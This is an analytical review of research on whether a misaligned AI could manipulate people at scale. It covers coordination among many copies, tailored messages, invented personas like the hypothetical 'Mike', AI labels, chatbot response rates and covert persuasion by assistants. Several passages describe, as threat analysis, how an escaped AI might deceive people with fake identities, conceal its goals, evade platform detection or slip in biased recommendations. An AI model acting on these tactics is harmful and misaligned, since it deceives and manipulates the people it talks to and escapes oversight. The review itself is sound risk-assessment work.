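A fundraising firm can pool its canvassers' records and run the same tests. The AI's advantage is that every copy can switch to the better version at once. People are slower to change, as the debaters' small gain from eight hours of coaching suggests.

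Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues give some idea of how much an AI could gain by learning. They compared eight strategies across 707 political issues, and none beat the instruction to supply facts. Two well-regarded techniques, moral reframing (putting a case in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

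They also used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would persuade the other person. At every turn the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction, which multiplied the cost of output by at least twelve. This added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for commercial models that their developers had already refined heavily. Training the open models to imitate the 9,000 or so most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. Learning from tens of thousands of conversations thus produced a useful improvement, but one far short of a leap to superhuman persuasion.

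Learning from earlier conversations also slows the AI down. If a million conversations start at once, none can benefit from the results of the others. To learn, the AI has to run them in waves, each lasting as long as the results take to appear. Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms of AI agents may run millions of small tests and spread the winning versions at machine speed. That is plausible for clicks and replies, which arrive within minutes or hours, but finding out which approach produces helpers who are still loyal after three months takes three months.

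### Working together

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* concedes that mass persuasion is harder when copies of an AI have no shared memory, but says they could coordinate through shared documents. It therefore advises governments to avoid huge memory banks shared by all their AI systems.

Most of the million conversations need very little information from the others. The copy talking to a nurse in Leeds needs her file, but not the file of a plumber in Lima. An ordinary database can record who has already contacted whom, so that two copies don't approach the nurse with conflicting stories, and store a fixed profile for each persona, so that its hometown stays the same from week to week.

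Coordination gets harder when copies need to use each other's discoveries, as with the councillor's mother. A million conversations produce billions of tokens, far too many for any copy to read. If the copies message each other instead, a thousand of them form almost 500,000 pairs. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the poor record of large agent teams to three problems: each agent has more to read as the group grows, shared work of unknown quality makes useful information hard to find, and the failure of individual agents can disrupt the team. The paper's own design, which moves coordination into a shared medium, kept improving up to 128 agents and could tolerate losing some of them midway.

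Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, tested teams of up to 1,024 agents. Each team had six hours to rebuild a large piece of software from scratch, without internet access or a central manager. Every agent announced which part of the work it was taking, posted short notes about facts it had confirmed and attempts that had failed, and merged its finished work into a common store. A single agent's version of pandoc, a document converter, passed 34 percent of the tests, compared with 51 percent for 128 agents and 55 percent for 1,024. Larger teams were also faster. A team of 8 took 90 minutes to pass 30 percent of the tests, while a team of 128 took 30 minutes.

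So large teams of copies can work together for hours, although sixteen times as many agents were only three times as fast, and the last eightfold increase added 4 percentage points. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can sustain engineering work for days and direct more than a thousand subordinate agents. But *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that coordination overhead grows non-linearly as agents join an unstructured team. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that performance peaked at intermediate complexity and that agents had trouble staying consistent at every scale. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found that when teams learn over long periods, larger ones scatter information, which can reduce what they gain from experience. An AI that cultivates people for months would face the same difficulty.

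Persuasion is easier than programming to split among many copies of an AI, because most conversations are independent and one that goes badly doesn't affect the next. But the copies have a harder time checking what they report to each other. A programming agent can run a test before it tells the others that something works, while a copy that notes "he is ready to help" is relying only on its own impression. Thousands of such notes could fill the shared record with wishful guesses.

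Copies of one model may also fail in the same way. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that they share a flaw that ruins every conversation, such as a turn of phrase that people have learned to recognize. Then the chance of finding one helper can't rise above 80 percent, whether the AI talks to 5,000 people or 5 million. Better coordination can catch some mistakes. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which errors grew 17.2-fold among agents working independently but only 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. But a coordinator that is a copy of the same model might miss the shared flaw.

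The AI could try each approach on a small group first, or vary its instructions and use several different models. Variety would also help with concealment, since platforms generally detect coordinated accounts by their suspiciously similar behavior, according to Schroeder and colleagues. But the more the copies differ, the less a lesson from one applies to the others. Different scripts also don't protect an operation that depends on a single supplier. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and gambling scams at the same time, along with fake police fines. The group used ChatGPT, and OpenAI was able to disrupt it.

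## Tailored messages and separate personas

Suppose an AI wants a bus driver named Joan to sign a petition for a new bypass. It has found her job on her profile page, so it starts by explaining how the road would reduce delays on her route. Joan replies that the bypass would run behind her garden and she worries about the noise. The AI stops mentioning delays and tells her about noise barriers. Throughout the conversation, it poses as Mike, a retired driver from the next town, whom it invented because Joan seemed likely to listen to someone like him.

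"Personalized" can refer to any of three things here. The opening is content chosen from a profile. The answer about noise barriers is an adaptive reply, which depends on what Joan has just said and requires no earlier knowledge of her. Mike is a persona built for her. Each can occur without the others. A leaflet for bus drivers relies on a profile but cannot answer Joan. A council's chatbot can discuss her garden without knowing who she is or pretending to be anyone, and Mike could send the same letter to the whole town. A profile can also mislead, since Joan may welcome bus delays if they earn her overtime.

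### What a profile adds

The largest test of profiles is the *Levers* study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political stance from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the stance again. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

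The researchers decided at random whether the AI received information about the participant, and they tried three methods of using it. In one, they added the participant's rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. In another, they trained models on earlier conversations paired with this information and details such as age, education and party. In the third, a separate model used the same details to pick the most promising of several draft replies. On average, the information added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Since the average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, the information made it about 5% more effective.

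Other changes mattered more:

| What the researchers changed or compared | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Picking the best of many drafts, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Picking the best of many drafts, open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
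| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the 3.5 points came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from general text. Many of the gains in persuasion came with more information. Across the eight persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

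They also picked out the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, instructions, training and personalization. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Each conversation contained about 22 claims, and about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

The gain from profiles may be small because a model without one still read everything the participant wrote, and over seven turns most people reveal what they care about. The 0.4 points therefore measure what a profile adds when the model is already adapting to the participant. A profile might add more to a one-way message, such as a letter, where the model can't learn from replies.

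The study's closest measure of the effect of adaptive replies is the gain from conversation over a written message. But the conversations took nine minutes, while most people can read a 200-word message in about one minute, so some of the gain probably came from extra time and extra facts. To isolate adaptation, researchers could have some participants read the AI's half of someone else's conversation. The poor results of deep canvassing, which relies on listening, are another reason not to give adaptation too much credit.

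### Why earlier studies found more

Earlier experiments seemed to show that tailoring made a much bigger difference. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 and early versions of ChatGPT write messages for different kinds of people, and tested them on 1,788 participants in seven small studies. For example, they requested one iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted participants were, the more they preferred the extraverted ad. In one study, participants were willing to pay $33 more for the phone in that ad for each standard deviation they scored higher in extraversion.

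Most of these studies, though, compared a matching message with one written for a different personality. If a quiet person dislikes an ad full of parties, that doesn't prove that an ad for quiet people works better than a good ad for everyone. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans short appeals for cancer charities that were generic, tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, or tailored to the opposite sort of person. Tailoring helped in one of their two experiments, and false tailoring hurt in the other. A study that compares only matched and mismatched messages measures the sum of these two effects.

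The studies also measured different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive a message seemed, or how much they would pay in a hypothetical purchase, while *Levers* measured whether people changed their position. In Matz and colleagues' most careful test, each participant saw only one version of each message. Matching messages still got better ratings, but the difference in willingness to pay was small enough to be due to chance. Ratings and results can also differ in conversations. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a charity chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave.

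*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited evidence for tailoring in conversation. The researchers had 900 people debate a social or political question for ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent who didn't have it. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 percent, which could have been chance.

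Both figures compare GPT-4 with people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the information, but their *Author Correction* (2026) explains that it was significant only because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49 percent increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from a slight decrease to more than a doubling. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, so the experiment was too small to settle whether the information helped.

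If the information did help, the format may be the reason. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. That left room for only one argument, and knowing something about the other person might have helped GPT-4 choose a good one. The models in *Levers* could instead try several arguments and see how the person reacted.

Researchers also disagree about which personal data to give a model. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts found that giving a model ten demographic facts about people did not make its political messages more persuasive. Teeny and Matz objected that demographics are too crude and that psychological traits would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that demographics strongly shape political attitudes and are the data real campaigns can get. The later *Levers* study went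 beyond demographics by supplying people's own explanations of their views, and still found only a small gain in persuasion.

None of these studies tested the personal details an AI could learn from a year of someone's email, such as their debts and grudges. These details might help it much more in asking for a favor than in arguing about pensions. Newer models might also make better use of a profile. The newest models in *Levers* date from early 2025. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it added the traits together instead of combining them, so they used one trait at a time.

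### What is left of premise 4

Premise 4 is that an AI can give each conversation its own content and its own persona. If *Levers* is right, an AI gains little by studying people before it tries to persuade them, because much of what it needs comes up as they talk. The part of the premise about content would then be easier to satisfy, since an AI that had escaped onto rented hardware could tailor its replies without first stealing a database of personal information.

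It also makes that part less important as a separate premise. A human canvasser can also leave out the delays and talk about noise barriers. The AI's advantage is that it can do this in a million conversations at once, which follows from premises 1 and 3.

Profiles are still useful for deciding whom to talk to, as in Herley's model of online fraud. If Joan's brother manages a data center, knowing this could be far more useful to an AI than a half-point shift on an attitude scale.

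### Invented people on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) summarizes the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version saw only the post. The personalized version also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third version was a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the AI wrote 16 drafts, a separate model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher reviewed the winning draft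 for harmful content.

The personalized version earned a delta for 18 percent of its comments, the generic version for 17 percent and the trained version for 9 percent. Ordinary users earned one for 3 percent of their direct replies. The one-point gap between the personalized and generic versions could easily be due to chance, which is consistent with *Levers*. Training on successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive.

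The comparison with human users is less reliable, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to humans or AI. The 3 percent includes hasty replies from anyone who chose to comment, while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also left out posts that had since been deleted, which reduced their sample from 1,061 to 478. Awarding a delta also takes little effort, and someone who awards one may return to their old opinion within days.

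Many of the comments used invented personas. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 percent claimed an identity of some kind. About 65 percent appealed to personal experience, and only 4 percent to credentials such as a degree.

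The Zurich researchers did not compare comments with and without an invented identity, so the experiment cannot show whether the identities helped. The researchers report that no user voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers in March 2025.

The users had not consented, and the forum bans AI-generated comments. The moderators filed a complaint with the university. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University feared that people on the forum would no longer trust that they were talking to humans. The researchers replied that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that they could not have run the study if they had disclosed the AI. The university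 gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended the project's value and called its risks minimal. The Decoder reported in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* that the team abandoned the study after the backlash.

### Personas that last

Most of the Zurich personas only had to be convincing for a single comment in each discussion, on a site where people don't use their real names. It would be much harder for Mike to stay convincing over months of contact with Joan.

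Schroeder and colleagues expect such lasting personas to become common. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They forecast that one operator could run thousands of these personas, which would settle into online communities and make it seem that everybody already agrees. They say the resulting harms would depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

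Their observations are more modest. They include deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, fabricated news outlets, and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, whose websites seem designed for programs that collect AI training data. None of these is a group of personas that hold conversations for months. The Zurich accounts come closer, but together they posted only about 13 comments a day, and a person reviewed each one.

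In one part of the forecast, several personas could work on the same target, which would add to the argument from parallel conversations. Joan may doubt Mike, but if two other people separately mention that they have signed the petition, she seems to have independent confirmation. In *Levers*, telling people that others agreed worked less well than giving them facts. But a single chatbot made that claim, and hearing it from three apparent strangers might be more convincing.

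Mike also has to be consistent to last. Current models can keep up a manner fairly easily. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) cites research in which people recognized the personality a model was imitating up to 80 percent of the time. Keeping facts consistent is harder, because a stored profile can keep his hometown the same, but the AI also has to keep track of whatever it made up on the spot to answer a question about his knee.

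Mike's account also needs a history, because a new account is a poor match for a man with forty years of stories about buses. An AI could prepare thousands of accounts in parallel, but it would still have to wait for them to age. Joan may then suggest a phone or video call, where a synthetic voice or face has to react without long pauses. If she asks to meet in person, or an employer asks for a passport, a good persona is no longer enough. The AI could pay someone to play Mike, but it would need an actor for every persona that had to appear in person, so a shortage of people would limit it again.

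To test what kind of persona people like, Eder and colleagues also had 1,000 participants discuss a controversial topic for three to five minutes with GPT-5, which played an extravert or an introvert and argued for or against a position. People found the AI more trustworthy, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little or no effect, and introverts trusted the introverted version less. So Mike should agree with Joan rather than share her temperament. He is trying to change her mind about the bypass, but he could spend the first few weeks agreeing with her about everything else.

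### If people know it is an AI

If an AI is just as persuasive when it admits what it is, it may not need a persona like Mike. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that people in early studies often found a message less persuasive when it had an AI label. Later experiments that measured changes in attitude have mostly found little difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a message about a policy, and it made no significant difference to the message's effect whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody.

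Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, repeated the test with live conversations. In their study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, using the most effective instructions from *Levers*. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. But participants learned almost nothing from the label, since 98 to 99 percent of them in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The researchers think the polished, fact-filled replies made this obvious. This is a problem for an AI with a human persona, because the long replies that make it persuasive also make it easy to recognize.

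Researchers can measure what a human persona adds only if participants believe they are talking to a human. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. GPT-4o wrote all the replies, and both groups changed their minds by about the same amount. However, only 45 percent of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, and 21 percent suspected an AI.

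*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference with a similar method. A chatbot argued against COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 7.9 points, compared with a control group, among people who thought they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist. The researchers had expected the opposite. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain part of the gap. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially on matters that affect their own health.

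They also excluded 87 participants who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those told it was. The 13.8 points thus describe people who believed the disguise. In Tomaino's experiments on matters of opinion, people instead changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. A human persona therefore probably helps with some topics and not others, and an AI that uses one will lose some targets who suspect it isn't human.

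Telling people what an AI is trying to do reduces its influence more clearly than telling them it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. This cut the effect by about half, to 6.3 points. The estimated effect was smaller on all 60 policy issues, and participants favored harsher penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. These results suggest that a chatbot could obey that rule and lose almost none of its influence, as long as it didn't disclose its purpose.

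A misaligned AI wouldn't volunteer its instructions. But if Joan discovers that Mike isn't real, she will learn that he is an AI and that someone or something wanted her signature. None of these experiments revealed the truth in the middle of a months-long friendship. The effect halved among people who had talked to a chatbot for a few minutes and had never trusted it with anything, so Joan might well react more strongly.

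## Getting people to reply and keep talking

Before Mike can tell Joan about noise barriers, Joan has to answer a message from a stranger. Getting her to notice the message and reply is reach. Keeping her in the conversation long enough to hear his case is sustained attention. In the yield formula, these conversion steps correspond to the response rate and the share who stay. Experiments with paid participants mostly skip them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that most research has examined only whether people accept an AI's message, although they first have to receive it.

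An AI with enough copies can send a million first messages at once and answer everyone who replies, but this doesn't make any one person more likely to reply.

### Chatbots that text voters

Several companies now sell American political campaigns chatbots that text with voters. Ace Parsi, a candidate in West Virginia, used them in the 2026 midterm elections. According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over once the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day.

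Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting company Vector Political, told NPR that the company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. NPR also reports that about 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. These figures seem inconsistent. If 5 to 10 percent of 2.5 million people had responded, that would be 125,000 to 250,000 people, at least four times the number of conversations Vector reported.

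Vector may have texted the same people repeatedly. If its 20,000 to 30,000 conversations were with the 5 to 10 percent who responded, it texted between 200,000 and 600,000 people, roughly four to twelve times each. Or it may count only the longer exchanges as conversations, which would give 12,500 to 50,000 (10 to 20 percent of 125,000 to 250,000), a range that includes the reported figure. Depending on which explanation is right, every million texts produced between 800 and 12,000 long conversations.

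Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The sender introduced itself as a virtual assistant and invited questions. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). That is a response rate of about 0.9 percent, and it may include people who only wrote back "stop". Taylor won by such a wide margin that nobody can tell whether the chatbot contributed.

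Other figures are in the same range. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports a response rate of 1.7 percent for one campaign and says 10 to 20 percent of responders stayed engaged for an hour or more, though an hour of texting may include only a few minutes of reading. The companies aKillion and Subtext reported a 2 percent response to nearly 71,000 texts, according to the trade site CMOtech US. They also advertised a peak rate of 4.77 percent as nearly five times the industry standard, which implies a standard of about 1 percent.

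Small payments don't seem to help much. Researchers at Yale ran Facebook ads offering people a dollar to talk about politics with an AI. The ads reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them stayed for at least two turns, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*.

| Outreach | Contacted | Responded | Share | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin court race | 1.1 million people | 10,000 | 0.9% | Group that sent the texts |
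| Vector Political, conversations per text | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8 to 1.2% | Vendor |
| Vector Political, response rate | Not stated | Not stated | 5 to 10% | Vendor |
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | Not stated | Not stated | 1.7% | Campaign, via CBS News |
| aKillion and Subtext | 71,000 texts | About 1,400 | 2% | Vendors |
| Facebook ads offering a dollar | 8,000 people | 73 | 0.9% | Researchers |

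Most of these figures come from companies that sell the chatbots or groups that paid for them. Both have a reason to make the response look good, so the true rates are unlikely to be much higher.

### Does parallelism help?

In *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026), Andrew Missey, who builds AI tools for voter outreach, argues that the hard part of messaging 100,000 people was handling the 20,000 replies, and that AI removes the limit on how many replies a campaign can handle.

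But 20,000 replies would be a response rate of 20 percent. At 1 percent, 100,000 texts bring in 1,000 replies, and six people could hold a 14-minute conversation with each respondent within a week. A million texts bring in 10,000 replies, or about 2,300 hours of conversation, which a large campaign could handle by having 15 people work for a month. Because so few people reply, few have to wait for a human persuader to be free, so the AI has less of an advantage over a human group than it would if all million people replied. The AI still has an advantage in speed, because replies tend to arrive soon after the texts go out. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, says its bots answer within 30 seconds and in any language.

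A low response rate also makes each conversation more expensive. Suppose a text costs one cent to send and 1 percent of people respond. The AI then spends a dollar on texts to start each conversation and a quarter of a cent on the conversation itself. If a success is worth $100, as in the earlier calculation, the AI has to succeed with about one respondent in 100 to break even, instead of one in 38,000. A human group with the same texting costs needs one in 18, instead of one in 22. With texting costs included, the success rate humans need is less than six times the rate the AI needs, rather than about 1,700 times. An AI that sent texts from stolen accounts would pay less, but it would have to get past the filters of phone companies and platforms.

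Chen and colleagues estimated that AI persuasion costs political campaigns $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to talk to the chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI was cheaper, but by much less than the price of tokens might suggest. They also judged that traditional campaigning was much easier to scale up, because campaigns can buy as many television ads as they can afford but have no comparable way to buy conversations.

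The estimate is based on two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, in which chatbots moved people about as much as videos did. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher both raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. In the second, on three issues, the chatbot did no better than campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. Conversation compared more favorably with ads in the Trump and Harris study, and the instructions given to these chatbots may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues told them to listen, show vulnerability and build rapport, which resembles the approach that did poorly in the *Levers* study. The chatbots also wrote a median of only 258 to 281 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the 294 words in a single typical reply from the AI that beat the debaters. A wordier chatbot might persuade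 more of the people who talk to it and cost less per persuaded voter, if people read what it writes.

Sending more messages can also lower the response rate for everyone. Jessica Alter, who chairs the nonprofit Tech for Campaigns, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. She thinks AI is a poor way to "rescue channels that people already hate". A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she got up to five political texts a day and had no idea who was on the other side. An AI's texts would compete with those for her attention, and sending more of them would add to the overload.

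### The average effect

Suppose an AI texts a million people and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, have a full conversation with it. Each of these people shifts by 13.9 points, which is what AI achieved in the experiments with crowd workers and debaters, and about 14 percent of the shift remains ten months later. Then:

average shift per person contacted = 0.01 × 13.9 = 0.139 points

average shift after ten months = 0.139 × 0.14 = 0.019 points

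The study of Trump and Harris voters implies that a traditional ad moves the people who see it by about one point. Such an ad would need to reach only 139,000 of the million people to match the first figure.

Better persuasion can't make up for how few people talk to the AI. If only 1 percent of the million talk to it, moving every one of them from 0 to 100 would raise the average across the million by only one point. If the AI persuaded no better than before but got 10 percent of people to talk, the average would rise by 1.39 points.

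The example also favors the AI by assuming that everyone who replies stays as long as a paid participant would, though the texting figures suggest that most leave after a few messages. People who answer political texts may differ from people who take surveys. Some already agree with the sender, and others reply because they enjoy an argument.

### Calling people on the phone

An AI could also phone people. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues there and at Purdue tested this in an experiment published in *PNAS* and described in Dolan's *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more* (2026). They recruited about 4,300 American adults through a survey company in May and June 2025 and asked them for their views on government spending on national defense and on aid to the poor. An AI then phoned each participant about one of the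 two topics, chosen at random, and argued for the opposite view. The calls lasted two to three minutes, GPT-4o wrote the replies, and the researchers used 14 synthetic voices (Век, *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками*, 2026).

On average, the calls moved people toward the AI's position. Whether the voice sounded male or female made no meaningful difference, which suggests that an AI choosing a persona needn't worry much about that choice. People shifted more on defense than on aid to the poor, and women shifted more than men. The results also suggest that AI persuasion doesn't depend on long written replies, since two minutes of speech leaves little room for facts.

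But the participants had signed up and knew that an AI would call. In 2024, the company Civox made hundreds of thousands of automated calls for about a dozen campaigns to voters who hadn't signed up. One campaign's calls opened with a voice introducing itself as Ashley, an "artificial intelligence volunteer". Civox said that fewer than 10% of people pick up such calls, whether the voice is human or artificial, and most people who answered Ashley hung up within seconds, according to The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024). Synthetic voices have improved since then, which may keep some people on the line for longer but doesn't help reach those who ignore calls from unknown numbers.

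### People who already talk to an AI

An AI may not need to contact strangers, because more than a billion people already talk to AI assistants by choice. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six of the best-known assistants had 121 million daily users in March 2025. People come back without prompting, so an assistant trying to influence its users would not have to get them to reply.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

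Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

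Stealth may have done so little because the topic came up too rarely, or because the arguments were too gentle when it did. Some evidence suggests that rarity matters. A study commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm estimated that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics a week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. That is very few for products with so many users, even if the estimate covers only Americans. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets gives an assistant few natural openings to discuss economic policy. The assistant could create more openings by changing the subject, but users would be more likely to notice.

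The gap between the two effects may also shrink with time. The open conversation came at the end, so its arguments were still fresh. If its effect faded as much as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured did over ten months, only about 0.05 standard deviations would remain, not far above the effect of stealth.

A chatbot can also offer an open conversation, though it can't force one. If people who accept shift as much as Kalla's third group did, about 5 percent of users would have to accept for the offer to match the effect of eight weeks of stealth on the yes-or-no question, and about 9 percent on the attitude scale. Only about 1 percent of strangers reply to a text, but an assistant that has been useful for months could plausibly do better.

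Kalla's result counts against a simple version of Barnes's argument, in which hours of contact are enough to give an AI the influence of a friend. It is weaker evidence about the AI companions she described, with which people would form an emotional bond. Kalla's chatbot slipped in arguments when it could, but the experiment wasn't designed to create such a bond. People may listen to a partner's politics partly because they care what the partner thinks of them, and eight weeks of help with spreadsheets probably doesn't make people care what a chatbot thinks of them. Users would also tell a companion about their money, jobs and quarrels, which would give it many more openings for its arguments.

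The experiment also doesn't test goals other than changing political opinions. Most people have some view on economic policy, but they often have no view on which of two products to buy, and that is when they ask an assistant. In an experiment that 虎嗅网 mentions, an AI covertly recommended one of two books and 68 percent of people chose it, compared with the 50 percent expected if the recommendation had no effect. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its*, report that many participants said a chatbot with hidden advertising had affected their decisions. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but the book experiment measured actual choices. If a small company asks its assistant where to rent servers, a misaligned AI might get what it wants with one bad recommendation, without changing anyone's beliefs about anything important.

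This route is open only to an AI that people already use. People talk to the assistant because it is useful, and running in parallel only lets it serve them all at once. An escaped copy on rented hardware has no such audience, so it would have to text strangers or build a popular product of its own.

### Is AI persuasion missing from the real world?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, campaigns and governments would already be using it with visible results. He looks for these results in elections and foreign propaganda and finds hardly any.

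Tadepalli's evidence from elections is the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads but acknowledged that the ads weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending and lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that if AI persuasion had worked, voters would have swung late toward the party using it, and the polls would have partly missed the swing. Republicans should therefore have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

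This is a fair objection to the idea that AI can already swing a national election, but it is a much weaker test of conversational persuasion, because people can't argue with an ad, even one generated by AI. AI makes ads cheaper to produce without changing how many people watch them. And if the ads or the chatbots had changed minds in September, the change would have shown up in the October polls, so the result would not have been a surprise on election day.

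The effect of chatbots would also have been too small to see in the election results. Even if Republicans had texted every voter in a race and 1 percent had stayed for a full conversation, the average voter would have moved by about 0.14 points on a 100-point scale. A four-point polling error could hide a much larger effect. The results would have looked about the same whether or not the chatbots were persuasive, so they are weak evidence of what happens once someone has joined a conversation. The low response rates Tadepalli cites are better evidence for his view than the results are.

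For propaganda, he relies on the reports OpenAI has published since 2024 about influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, where low scores mean that an operation gained no traction with real audiences. The operations could produce as much text as they liked but had no way to make people read it. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

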